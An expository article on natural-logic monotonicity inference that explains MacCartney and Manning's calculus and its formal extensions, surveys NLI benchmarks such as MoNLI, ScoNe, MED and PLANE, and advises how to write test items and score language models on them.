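Some verbs imply whether the action they introduce took place. For example, "managed to escape" implies escaping, and "refused to fight" implies not fighting. Linguists call these verbs implicatives and classify them by what they imply in affirmative and negated sentences. MacCartney and Manning used this classification to determine which lexical relation results from deleting the verb. The verb in the final row of the table, "want", is not an implicative, because wanting to fly implies neither flying nor not flying.

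| Phrase deleted | Affirmative sentence implies | Negated sentence implies | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| managed to (escape) | he escaped | he did not escape | equivalence |
| was forced to (sell) | he sold | nothing | forward |
| was permitted to (live) | nothing | he did not live | reverse |
| forgot to (pay) | he did not pay | he paid | negation |
| refused to (fight) | he did not fight | nothing | alternation |
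| hesitated to (ask) | nothing | he asked | cover |
| wanted to (fly) | nothing | nothing | independence |

Each relation follows from the two columns before it. For example, "He refused to fight" and "He fought" are in alternation because they cannot both be true but can both be false. Someone who did not refuse may still not have fought, perhaps because nobody asked him to.

The next derivation starts from "We were not permitted to smoke" and ends with "We smoked Cuban cigars". It ignores changes of tense and auxiliary verbs, as MacCartney and Manning do by treating them as equivalence.

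| Edit | New sentence | Lexical relation | Projected relation | Joined relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete "permitted to" | We did not smoke | reverse | forward | forward |
| delete "not" | We smoked | negation | negation | alternation |
| insert "Cuban cigars" | We smoked Cuban cigars | reverse | reverse | alternation |

Deleting "permitted to" gives reverse entailment, which "not" turns into forward entailment. Deleting "not" then gives negation. Joining forward entailment with negation gives alternation, because a premise that entails that we did not smoke rules out that we smoked. "We smoked Cuban cigars" is a narrower claim than "we smoked", so the premise rules it out too, and the label is "contradiction".

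The calculation follows the rules, but many English speakers would reject the label, because people sometimes smoke where they are not permitted to. The error comes from the entry for "permit", which treats a lack of permission as proof that the action did not happen. "Manage" is a safer choice for a test. Starting from "We did not manage to smoke", the same three edits give equivalence, negation and reverse entailment. These also join to make alternation, and few readers would dispute that contradiction.

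### Where the procedure loses the answer

Joining two of the seven relations does not always produce one of the seven. MacCartney illustrates this by joining alternation with itself. Gasoline and petrol both exclude water and are the same thing, while roses and daisies both exclude orchids and also exclude each other. If we know only that x and z both exclude y, five relations between x and z are possible. Of the 49 possible joins, 17 are indeterminate in this way. Eight are the dashes in the table above, and the other nine involve independence.

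The label is still determined in two of the 17 cases, because joining reverse entailment or cover with independence leaves only relations that mean "neutral". In the other 15, the remaining relations allow at least two labels. MacCartney and Manning's program treats all 17 results as independence and so answers "neutral". That is reasonable for a program that must give an answer, but in an answer key "neutral" could then mean either "neither follows" or "the procedure cannot tell". Test writers should discard items that fall in those 15 cases or settle the label another way, for instance by describing two situations compatible with the premise, one where the hypothesis is true and one where it is false.

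Uncertainty also grows with each uninformative join. In MacCartney and Manning's computer experiments with randomly chosen relations, it took an average of five joins to reach a result compatible with all seven relations, and further joins can't narrow that result. Real edits aren't random, and a chain of forward entailments stays informative at any length. But if a test writer picks edits at random, few long items will have a known label, so long items need edits whose joins are determinate at every step.

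The order of edits can affect whether information is lost. MacCartney turns "The doctor didn't hesitate to recommend Prozac" into "The doctor recommended medication" with three edits, and tries them in all six orders. The intermediate relations differ, but every order ends in forward entailment. A more contrived example goes from the premise "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" to the hypothesis "James Dean didn't dance without pants". Deleting "refuse to" and then inserting "not" gives alternation joined with negation, which is forward entailment, and the remaining edits preserve it. If "not" is inserted first, the result is "refuse not to move", and the projected relation is alternation. Deleting "refuse to" then gives alternation again, so the join is indeterminate, and after one more edit no information is left.

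Here, applying the changes in a bad order makes the answer uninformative but not wrong. Good orders can differ in their intermediate relations, so a given pair of sentences has no single correct list of these relations. An answer key that covers the intermediate steps must either fix an order or accept every order that succeeds.

No order helps with De Morgan's laws for quantifiers, which relate "not all" to "some … not" and "not some" to "all … not". "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" are equivalent, but the procedure cannot show it:

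| Edit | New sentence | Lexical relation | Projected relation | Joined relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete "not" | All birds fly | negation | negation | negation |
| replace "all" with "some" | Some birds fly | forward | forward | cover |
| insert "not" | Some birds do not fly | negation | cover | indeterminate |

The result rules out contradiction but does not decide between "entailment" and "neutral". All six orders of the edits end the same way. MacCartney considers treating the last two edits as a single edit that gives negation, which would solve this case, but dismisses this as ad hoc. A program that generated an answer key with MacCartney and Manning's method would therefore label these pairs "neutral" and mark a model wrong for correctly answering "entailment".

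The procedure also cannot handle arguments with several premises, because it works by transforming a single sentence into another. For example, it cannot combine "If it rains, the match is off" with "It is raining" to conclude that the match is off. As a partial workaround, the test writer can record "man" as narrower than "mortal", which lets the procedure derive "Socrates is mortal" from "Socrates is a man", with "All men are mortal" as a hidden assumption. This suits items with one premise and uncontroversial background facts.

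Verbs like "admit" cause a different problem because they presuppose that what follows them is true. "He admitted that he knew" implies that he knew, so deleting "admit that" seems to give forward entailment. "Not" should turn this into reverse entailment, which would make "He didn't know" a neutral hypothesis for the premise "He didn't admit that he knew". But the negated premise still presupposes that he knew, so it contradicts the hypothesis. The signature for "not" doesn't account for presuppositions, which survive negation. MacCartney's program uses the faulty rule because it gives the right answer in most cases. *Presupposed Content and Entailments in Natural Language Inference* (Clausen and Manning, 2009) extends the model to compute presuppositions separately. A test built on the original model should leave these verbs out.

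### Putting the model on a formal footing

MacCartney does not prove that the procedure is sound, and discusses a possible counterexample from an anonymous reviewer. It involves a hypothetical adverb, "X-ly", that adds nothing to a verb's meaning but reverses the direction of inference. Going from "John runs X-ly" to "John moves" gives forward entailment if one deletes the adverb first but reverse entailment if one replaces the verb first, and the two results cannot both be right. MacCartney knows of no such word but cannot rule one out.

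Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, gives a proof by defining signatures through what functions do to meanings. "X-ly" is impossible under such definitions, since an adverb that leaves every meaning unchanged also leaves their order unchanged. Icard uses monotone and antitone functions, plus four properties that describe how a function interacts with "and" and "or". "Every", for example, is multiplicative in its verb phrase, because everyone was both early and late exactly when everyone was early and everyone was late. Nobody can be both, so the two "everyone" sentences cannot both be true if there was anyone at all. This is why "every" preserves alternation in that place. "No" is anti-additive, the property that the previous section illustrated with kelp and carrots, which is why it turns cover into alternation.

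With combinations of these properties, Icard needs only nine signatures for all the English expressions he considers. He proves that the method for computing the signature of a position is sound, and so is the calculus built on it. His main example changes a sentence in three places. The premise is "Every job that involves a giant squid is dangerous", and the hypothesis is "Not every job that involves a cephalopod is safe":

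- Replacing "dangerous" with "safe" gives alternation, which "every" preserves.
- Replacing "giant squid" with the broader "cephalopod" gives forward entailment, which "every" turns into reverse entailment. Joined with alternation, this gives alternation.
- Replacing "every" with "not every" gives negation. Joined with alternation, this gives forward entailment.

All six orders lead to this result. But Icard also shows that an unnecessary edit can lose an inference. "Some squid" entails "some cephalopod" in one step. If "squid" is first changed to "octopus" and then to "cephalopod", the first step gives independence, because "some" turns alternation into independence. Later steps can't recover the entailment.

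Icard's calculus is not complete, and it cannot prove De Morgan's laws in general. In *Synthetic logic*, Djalali (2014) proves that a smaller system, which covers joins but not projection, is complete. He turns each determinate join of the six relations other than independence into a proof rule. For example, from "x is narrower than y" and "y excludes z", one may conclude "x excludes z". He also adds rules for swapping the two terms and for complements such as "dog" and "non-dog". With these rules, every relation that follows from a list of assumed relations has a proof. The system omits the eight indeterminate joins because their results have the form "this relation or that one", and it has no "or".

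Djalali suggests reading the assumptions as a lexicon, so test writers can use his system to check a list of word relations for consistency. If the list is inconsistent, the rules can derive two different relations for the same pair of words. For example, a list might record that x is narrower than y, that y is equivalent to z, and that x is the negation of z. Each entry could look plausible on its own, but the first two imply that x is narrower than z, which contradicts the third.

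### The NatLog system

*Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference* (2008) describes MacCartney and Manning's program, NatLog, which took the edits from human annotators or other programs. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples then predicted each lexical relation, using sources such as WordNet, a database of relations between words. To project the relations, NatLog looked for words like "not" and "every" in an automatically produced parse of the sentence and used hand-written patterns to work out which other words they applied to. Its scores therefore depend on the quality of these components as well as on the theory.

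NatLog's 70% accuracy on FraCaS was measured with three labels and only on problems with a single premise, which leaves out about 44% of the collection. When it answered "entailment", it was right 89% of the time (its precision). Results varied with how well the theory covered the topic. NatLog answered all but one of the quantifier problems correctly and scored 87% across the five sections most relevant to natural logic. It did much worse on topics the theory does not address, such as ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader must supply.

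RTE3, the 2007 round of the NLI competition, was harder for NatLog. The premises were longer, and many problems depended on paraphrase or on reasoning about time. NatLog alone scored 59% on a two-label task where guessing would get about half right. Adding it to an existing Stanford system raised that system's accuracy by 4%. Icard and Moss note that on the competition data NatLog was more precise than the Stanford system but found far fewer of the entailments. The theory would produce some of this pattern even with perfect components, because NatLog answers "not entailed" whenever a join leaves the relation open.

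## Writing test items and checking their labels

Natural logic can label any number of sentence pairs, but a model can also label many of them correctly by using shortcuts. Test writers therefore need items on which natural logic and a shortcut give different answers. They need more than one kind of item because different shortcuts fail on different sentences.

### Crossing positions with replacements

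The basic design combines upward and downward positions with broader and narrower replacement words. The last column shows the answers from a shortcut based only on the word relation, which gives "entailment" whenever the new word is broader.

| Position | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward | Nora bought a laptop | Nora bought a computer | entailment | entailment |
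| upward | Nora bought a computer | Nora bought a laptop | neutral | neutral |
| downward | Nora did not buy a computer | Nora did not buy a laptop | entailment | neutral |
| downward | Nora did not buy a laptop | Nora did not buy a computer | neutral | entailment |

The shortcut scores 100% on upward items, 0% on downward items and 50% overall. Random guessing also scores 50% overall, but about 50% on each type, so scoring the types separately distinguishes the two. Word overlap is the same within each row of the table, and a rule that answers "entailment" to every close match gets two of the four items right.

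Leaving out cells creates new shortcuts. If a test writer only makes words narrower, every upward item is neutral and every downward item is an entailment. A model could then label every item correctly by answering "entailment" whenever "not" appears, without comparing the two sentences.

Even with all four cells, the hypothesis alone can reveal the label. A model might guess from a general word like "computer" that the premise contained a narrower one. It would still have to work out the position, but not how the two words relate. Longer chains of words make this harder. In "poodle", "dog", "mammal", "animal", the word "dog" is broader than one neighbour and narrower than the other, so its presence in the hypothesis doesn't determine the label. If a chain has n words and the test uses each neighbouring pair in both orders, a rule that uses only the hypothesis can score at most n/(2n − 2).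 That is 100% for two words, 67% for four and 63% for five.

### Contexts that separate the rules

The two-by-two design detects a model that ignores negation, but not one that reverses the word relation whenever a negative word appears, because "not" governs the edited word in every downward item. The next table adds contexts that detect the second kind of model. Each blank takes "laptop" and "computer" in both orders, so a rule that misjudges the position gets both items wrong. The negative words here are "not", "no" and "without", and the last rule also counts "every" and "at most" as reversing words.

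| Context | Position | Follow the word relation | Reverse if any negative word | Reverse if odd number of negative words | Reverse if odd number of reversing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora bought a __ | upward | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nora did not buy a __ | downward | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nora, who was not in a hurry, bought a __ | upward | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Nora, who was not in a hurry, did not buy a __ | downward | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
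| No student without a __ passed | upward | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Every student with a __ passed | downward | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Every student bought a __ | upward | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| At most three students bought a __ | downward | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Contexts right | | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Three of the rules get exactly half the contexts right, but not the same half. Scores for each context would therefore show which rule a model resembles, but an average over the whole set would not. The fourth rule covers every reversing word and still fails, because it doesn't account for which words each one governs.

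### Datasets built around negation

Geiger and colleagues made MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 items, for their experiments. They took sentences from SNLI, replaced one noun with a broader or narrower one from WordNet, and used each pair in both orders, so exactly half the labels are "entailment". They removed unnatural sentences by hand and used only replacement words that occur in SNLI's training data, so a model trained on SNLI cannot fail simply because the vocabulary is new. "Not" governs the replaced noun in 1,202 items, and no reversing word governs it in the other 1,476.

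A model that followed the word relation alone would score 55% on MoNLI, getting every item without "not" right and every item with it wrong. Reversing the relation whenever "not" is present is enough to score 100%, so MoNLI cannot show whether a model can identify which words "not" governs. The negated items also give away a little information about their labels, though the source is unclear. A copy of BERT without pretraining scored 62% on them after training on other negated items with different word pairs, when it should have scored near 50%.

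She, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *ScoNe*, addressed the problem of scope, meaning which part of a sentence a negation governs. They turned each negated MoNLI item into a set of six, for 7,212 items in all. The word relation stays as it is in four of the six versions:

- no negation;
- one negation that does not govern the edited word;
- two negations that do not govern it;
- two negations that both govern it, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse".

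It reverses in the other two, where exactly one negation governs the word, either alone or alongside another that does not. Ignoring negation is therefore right in four of the six versions. Reversing whenever there is exactly one negation, whatever it governs, is also right in four, but it fails when the only negation does not govern the word and when only one of two negations does. Reversing whenever there is any negation is right in three. A model that scores 67% could be following either of the first two rules, and only its scores on the separate versions would show which.

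A model can get all of ScoNe's items right by correctly counting the negations that govern the edited word, so ScoNe does not test whether the model can handle relations reversed by "every".

### Datasets with quantifiers

Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, generated 10,000 monotonicity items from a small grammar with 119 words, 14 kinds of quantifier and up to three relative clauses per sentence. They entered each word's monotonicity profile by hand and controlled every sentence structure, so they could prove the direction marks correct. Unlike MoNLI and ScoNe, the set includes contradictions, made by rules such as replacing "some" with "no" or negating the main verb. Anyone copying the second rule should check the subject first, because "Some dogs danced" and "Some dogs did not dance" can both be true.

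Although the labels were correct, a model could often predict them from one sentence. A simple network that saw only the hypothesis scored 57%, and one that saw only the premise scored about the same, while always choosing the most common label scored 34%. A model should not be able to beat 34% by 23 points without seeing both sentences, though Richardson and colleagues take the low baseline scores as a sign that the items are hard. Seeing both sentences raised the simple network's score only to 59%, so most of what it learned was available from one sentence.

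For more varied language, researchers have edited existing text. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) built *HELP*, a set of about 36,000 training pairs, by automatically editing sentences from the Parallel Meaning Bank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations. The edits replaced words using WordNet or dropped modifiers. They deliberately included more downward pairs (21,192) than upward ones (7,784) because downward inferences are rare in ordinary NLI data. A model trained mainly on HELP could learn to reverse the relation by default, so a test of that model needs plenty of upward items.

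*Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) describes the same group's test set, MED, which combines crowdsourced pairs with examples from linguistics. The researchers used a program to mark positions in Parallel Meaning Bank sentences, then asked crowd workers to rewrite an underlined phrase in three more specific ways. They used the calculus to label each of the resulting 15,339 pairs. Three workers then judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those for which all three judgments matched the calculus label. They also swapped premise and hypothesis where possible, which brought the total to 4,068. Another 1,314 pairs came from linguistics publications and older test sets.

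MED's labels are almost evenly balanced, with 2,715 entailments and 2,667 non-entailments, but its positions are not. It has 1,820 upward items, 3,270 downward items and 292 where neither direction is safe. A model that always follows the word relation gets roughly 34% right, while one that always reverses it gets roughly 61%. A model could therefore improve on MED by switching from the first rule to the second, still ignoring the word's position. Averaging the upward and downward scores would reveal this, since both rules come out near 50%. Always reversing also fails on MED's 240 items with two reversals that cancel, such as "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", which entails "Every cook who is not a man ran".

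Yanaka and colleagues also tested models on MED's hypotheses alone. They conclude from the models' scores of 24% and 41% that the hypotheses do not reveal the labels. But they had trained the models on other datasets, so the scores show only that cues learned from those datasets don't predict MED's labels. MED's hypotheses could still contain other cues to the labels.

NLI-XY comes closest to a full two-by-two design. In *Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI*, Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) combined contexts, which are sentences with a blank, with word pairs to fill them. The contexts came mostly from MED and HELP, and the word pairs mostly from MoNLI. Each context has a direction label and each word pair a relation label, and together these determine the answer. A model is probably getting the context wrong if it fails on that context with many different word pairs,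 and the word relation wrong if it fails on the same pair in many contexts.

The test portion has 5,356 items. Each inclusion relation appears 1,103 times in upward contexts and 1,066 times in downward ones, and the other 1,018 items use words where neither includes the other. A model that follows only the word relation gets all 1,018 right, because unrelated words give no entailment in either direction. These items raise its score from 51% to 60%, so it is best to report them separately. No context or word pair in the test portion appears in the training portion.

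Combining contexts and words freely also produces nonsense. One NLI-XY pair goes from "I did not swim in a person" to "I did not swim in an Irishman". The inference is valid, but a model's wrong answer might reflect the strange sentences. Treating each context as a single unit is another limit. Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models*, say that such a logic models only one level of composition. It represents the blank in "No student without a __ passed" as upward, but not the two reversals that made it so.

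### Adjectives and exclusion

PLANE tests a different kind of composition, between an adjective and a noun. Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, generated about 1.9 million items from 312 adjectives in three classes. The class determines what follows:

| Inference | "red" (intersective) | "small" (subsective) | "fake" (intensional) |
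|---|---|---|---|
| drop the adjective | red car → car: yes | small elephant → elephant: yes | fake gun → gun: no |
| drop it and broaden the noun | red car → vehicle: yes | small elephant → animal: yes | fake gun → weapon: no |
| keep it and broaden the noun | red car → red vehicle: yes | small elephant → small animal: no | fake gun → fake weapon: yes |

A model that compares only the nouns answers "yes" every time, which is right in six of the nine cells. It gets every intersective item right, so correct answers on those items alone are not evidence of composition. Items from the other two classes can reveal this shortcut. PLANE contains no downward positions, so it cannot test whether a model handles reversals. Researchers still use PLANE, for instance in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026).

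Some of Bertolini and colleagues' labels are open to dispute. They label "small mouse → small animal" as "no" because recognizing that it is true takes knowledge about mice. A model that has this knowledge would lose a point for using it. Their rule for intensional adjectives makes "former president" entail "former politician", but a former president may still be a politician.

None of the sets so far tests all seven relations of MacCartney and Manning's model. Akoju, Vacareanu and colleagues (2023) attempted this with SICCK, which they introduced in *Synthetic Dataset for Evaluating Complex Compositional Knowledge for Natural Language Inference*. They took 15 pairs from SICK, an older NLI dataset, and added words such as "every" and "not", or adverbs such as "happily", to the subject, verb or object. Five annotators labelled the resulting 1,304 pairs with the seven relations. Because more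 than one word or position changes, neither word overlap nor a single word relation is enough to determine every answer.

The labels are less reliable than the design. Agreement between annotators was low at first (a kappa below 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and 260 pairs still have the label "negation or alternation". Only one pair has the plain label "cover". The published label counts add up to 1,087, which is 217 short of the total. Akoju and colleagues give "Every turtle is following the fish" and "Every fish is following the turtle" as an example of negation, because no turtle is a fish. But two sentences are in the negation relation only if exactly one of them must be true, and here both could be false. The annotators compared the animals instead of the situations in which the sentences are true.

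### Checking positions by program and by hand

A second program can find suspicious labels in a large set. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) describes a tagger that looks for words such as "not", "every" and "most" and uses a parse of the sentence to estimate what they govern. The direction it assigned at the edited position matched MED's on 88.3% of items, compared with 80.7% when it assigned one direction to the whole sentence.

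The difference comes mainly from upward items. The whole-sentence version marked 653 of them as downward, while the version that checks the edited position marked 115. A reversing word elsewhere in the sentence can change the whole-sentence version's answer, so it makes the same kind of mistake as the shortcut that reverses whenever a negative word is present. An answer key should therefore record the direction at the edited word.

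The tagger agrees with 88.3% of MED's labels. The other 11.7% may include the tagger's own errors, because it is deliberately simple and does not combine nested reversals. Choi also revised the tagger's rules twice after comparing them with MED, so agreement might be lower on a new set. The disagreements are best used as a list of items for a person to check.

Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, checked the tagger by hand on 200 ordinary NLI hypotheses and found 87.5% agreement. In an earlier round without written instructions, agreement was only 13.5% because the rater had judged how each hypothesis related to its premise instead of whether it contained an expression that affects direction. Instructions therefore need to specify exactly which property to label, even for an expert.

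### Contested operators and word senses

About ten of the 25 disagreements in that check involved words whose direction semanticists dispute. "Only" was the clearest case. The tagger treats it as neither upward nor downward, while the human rater marked sentences containing it as downward four times and upward three times. Whether "only" permits narrowing depends on an extra assumption, as in the earlier example of John and the vegetables. Test writers can state that assumption in the premise or avoid "only".

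Yanaka and colleagues list "many" as upward in both places, but Choi's tagger treats it as neither. As with "few", the direction in the noun place depends on whether "many" refers to a number or a share. The verb phrase is upward on both readings, so a test can still use "many" safely if it changes only the verb phrase.

Errors in word relations are harder to find with a tagger, because the direction marked for a position can be correct even when the replacement word is wrong. HELP contains the inference from "If there's no water, there's no whisky" to "If there's no facility, there's no whisky". WordNet has a sense of "water" that means a water supply, which is a kind of facility, but whisky needs the liquid. HELP also lists this pair as downward, although "if" and "no" each reverse the direction, which makes the position upward. Yanaka and colleagues read 500 HELP pairs and found 146 unnatural.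 They kept such pairs because they wanted training data, but unnatural pairs in a test set would make failures hard to interpret.

PLANE always uses the first sense that WordNet lists, which will sometimes be the wrong one for the phrase. Human checking doesn't catch every problem either. In one crowdsourced MED item, "He approached the boy reading a magazine" is labeled as entailing "He approached the boy reading a book", though many readers would deny that a magazine is a book. In another, "You don't like love stories and sad endings" is labeled as not entailing "You don't like love stories". That label is correct if "not" applies to the combination, but people often use such a sentence to mean that you like neither.

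### Do people find these inferences hard?

If people also fail an item, failing it does not distinguish a model from people. Yanaka and colleagues cite work by Bart Geurts and Frans van der Slik (2005), which found that people have difficulty with some inferences with "or" and downward positions. In experiments by Chemla and colleagues, people also often misjudged downward positions.

A general readiness to answer "entailment" could explain why the crowd judgments behind MED seem to point the other way. All three workers agreed with the calculus on 28% of the downward pairs and 15% of the upward ones. But these workers saw only narrower replacements, so the expected answer was always "entailment" for downward pairs and "non-entailment" for upward ones. No worker agreed with the calculus on 3,650 pairs, about 24% of the total (the paper misprints this as 37.8%). Workers could also choose "unnatural",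 so some of those answers were complaints about the sentence. The finished dataset can't settle the matter, because its crowdsourced part began with pairs on which everyone agreed.

Choi's main study looked at disagreement in ordinary NLI data, using 3,113 items from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. Annotators disagreed somewhat more when the hypothesis contained a word that creates a downward or non-monotone position. In a random pair of items, one with such a word and one without, the item with the word is more likely to have the higher disagreement, by a margin of 28 percentage points. The size of this effect is uncertain because about 11% of the hypotheses that the tagger put in the group with such words did not belong there. Choi calculated that if these errors were concentrated on the most disputed items, the difference could be negligible.

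The difference also predicts little about individual items, since direction classes explained only 3 to 4% of the variation in disagreement. In a smaller set of 498 items with annotators' explanations, the reasons for disagreement were much the same in both groups, with no detectable rise in conflicts about logical structure.

ChaosNLI includes only SNLI and MNLI items on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed, so it leaves out the easy ones. Choi then repeated the comparison on about 20,000 items without that restriction, and the predicted effect did not appear. Items with direction-changing words had slightly more agreement, though the difference was too small to matter. The earlier result therefore probably depends on having selected disputed items.

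Neither study directly measures how hard downward inferences are, because a hypothesis can contain "not" or "every" without the answer depending on a replacement in a downward position. A better experiment would give people items from all four cells of the two-by-two design, with the same words in each cell, so that a preference for answering "entailment" could not be mistaken for a difference between positions.

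Such an experiment should also separate validity from what people would naturally say. "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", but people may reject the second sentence because nothing explains why it mentions a cat. Yanaka and colleagues offer this as a reason why people resist downward inferences, but the example is an upward inference, because adding "or" broadens a phrase in an upward position. Odd wording can affect judgments in either direction, so the wording should be equally natural in all four cells.

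### A checklist for test writers

- Use both replacements in both positions, with equal numbers in all four cells.
- Include negations that do not govern the edited word, pairs of reversals that cancel, and reversing words that are not negative.
- Write down what each shortcut would answer before testing a model, and report scores for each type of context.
- Use the same word as the broader term in some items and the narrower term in others. Then train one model on the hypotheses alone and another on the premises alone to look for leaks.
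- Check each word relation in the sense that the sentence requires, and remove sentences that make no sense.
- Avoid positions whose direction is disputed, or make the intended reading explicit.
- For every neutral item, describe one situation where premise and hypothesis are both true and one where only the premise is.
- Ask several people to judge a sample from every cell, using written instructions, and keep a record of the items they reject.

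## Measuring the answers models give

After creating the test items, a researcher has to decide how to present them to a model and how to score its answers. Either decision can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### Asking the question

A zero-shot test gives the model instructions only, while a few-shot test adds some solved examples to the prompt. Solved examples make the format clear to the model, but they can also reveal a pattern that lets it answer without reasoning. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2023) avoided them because the items within each group were so alike that a model could learn the answer from a few.

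Small changes in a prompt's wording also affect accuracy. She and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) on ScoNe's items with six zero-shot prompts, and overall accuracy ranged from 50% to 73%. The lowest-scoring prompt listed the premise and hypothesis after the letters P and H and left a space after L, for "label". The scoring rule counted any reply containing "yes" as "entailment" and every other reply as "neutral", but this prompt never mentioned yes or no. It scored 50% on all six versions of the items, which is what a model gets if it never writes "yes".

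Trying the prompt on ordinary items first can catch such problems. The prompt that Basmov and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's models scored 71% on a sample of SNLI. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored only 39% with it, so they switched to another prompt, which raised the score to 61%. Without that check, they could have mistaken errors caused by the prompt for a failure to handle monotonicity.

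The set of allowed labels also affects the score, so scores with different label sets are not comparable. Basmov and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a set of 100 MED items whose correct label was "neutral", and let it choose between "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". It answered "neutral" on 28% of them and "contradiction" on 50%. MED itself has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so both answers would count as correct under its scheme, for a score of 78%. On 100 items whose correct label was "entailment", the model scored 25% under either scheme. Averaged over the two groups, the same replies therefore score about 27% with three labels and 52% with two.

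### Scoring by position, by answer and by set

Suppose a test has 100 items, most of them upward, and a model gets these results:

| Position | New word | Correct label | Items | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| upward | broader | entailment | 40 | 38 |
| upward | narrower | neutral | 40 | 38 |
| downward | narrower | entailment | 10 | 1 |
| downward | broader | neutral | 10 | 1 |
| all | | | 100 | 78 |

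The overall accuracy of 78% does not show that the model gets 95% of the upward items right but only 10% of the downward ones. Splitting the items by correct label or by word relation would not reveal this either, since the model gets 39 of 50 right in each group. The average of the upward and downward scores is 52.5%, and unlike the overall accuracy, it does not depend on the share of upward items in the test.

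A split by position can miss other failures. A model that answers "entailment" to everything would score 50% on both upward and downward items, the same as if it were guessing. A split by label would reveal this answer bias, a preference for one answer whatever the question, because the model would score 100% on one label and 0% on the other. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measures answer bias with a "competence floor", which is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and random guessing gives about 50%. The model in the table would have a floor of 78%, but the floor doesn't separate upward from downward items, so a test of monotonicity needs the scores for all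 four cells.

Another method is to give credit only when a model gets every member of a contrast set right. A contrast set is a group of items that differ in controlled ways, such as the four items about Nora's laptop in the basic two-by-two design. A model that just follows the word relation gets two of those four right, so it receives no credit. Random guessing also succeeds less often, getting all four right one time in 16 with two labels and one time in 81 with three. However, the method penalizes occasional slips heavily. A model that is right on 95% of items, with its errors scattered at random, completes 81% of sets of four and 74% of sets of six. A single doubtful label also makes the result for its whole set unreliable.

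*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on pairs of equivalent ordering problems. GPT-5-mini got both problems right in only 55% of pairs and just one right in 33%, even though its accuracy was similar on the original problems (70%) and the equivalent versions (72%). GPT-5 did better, with 94% of the originals right, 87% of the equivalent versions, and both in 84% of pairs. Agreement between the two answers is not enough by itself, because a weak model can make the same mistake twice.

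### Results up to 2023

When Yanaka and colleagues released MED in 2019, they tested models trained on SNLI or MNLI, and none reached 55%. BERT trained on MNLI scored 45% overall, with 83% on upward items and 23% on downward ones. This split is fairly close to what a model would get by following the word relation in both kinds of context. Adding HELP to the training data brought BERT to 76% on upward items and 70% on downward ones.

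ScoNe's six versions give a more detailed profile. The table shows percent accuracy for GPT-3.5 and for DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. The GPT-3.5 results use the best prompt that She and colleagues found, which included solved examples and asked for written reasoning. For DeBERTa, they started with a model already trained on MNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset, then trained it further on MoNLI.

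| Negations in the sentence | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with MoNLI | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| one, not governing the word | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| two, neither governing it | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| two, both governing it | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
| one, governing it | 5.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
| two, only one governing it | 5.0 | 100.0 | 43 |
| overall | 58 | 82 | 82 |

Before the extra training, DeBERTa answered almost as if the negations were absent. Training on MoNLI taught it to reverse the word relation under a negation, but not that two reversals cancel, which no MoNLI item requires. GPT-3.5 had the same overall score as DeBERTa with MoNLI but nearly the opposite weakness. It did worst when exactly one of two negations mattered and did well when the two cancelled, though ignoring both also gives the right answer in that case. Scoring whole sets would have separated the two models,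 because a model must answer every version in a set correctly to complete it. The share of sets a model completes therefore can't exceed its accuracy on its worst version, which was 9% for DeBERTa with MoNLI and 43% for GPT-3.5.

When DeBERTa was also trained on ScoNe's own items, it scored 100% on every version, using word pairs that had not occurred in training. GPT-3.5 also improved when the task looked more like ordinary text. The researchers wrote 74 sets of three unfinished stories. In one set, Glen either likes or does not like learning math, then finds that his new school requires calculus. The model's continuations fitted the story 92% of the time without examples and 95% with them. The question format may therefore explain part of the model's trouble with ScoNe. But fitting a story is a looser requirement than choosing the right label, and the researchers judged the fit by hand.

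Other tests of the period were no more favourable. On a collection of monotonicity items that included MED, GPT-3.5 stayed near 50%, about 6 points above the original GPT-3, and solved examples raised its score by only 0.4 points. Basmov and colleagues also tested people, who got 89% of the MED entailment items and 94% of the neutral ones right:

| Tested on MED samples | Entailment items | Neutral items |
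|---|---|---|
| people | 89% | 94% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70% | 56% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 43% | 42% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 36% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 28% |

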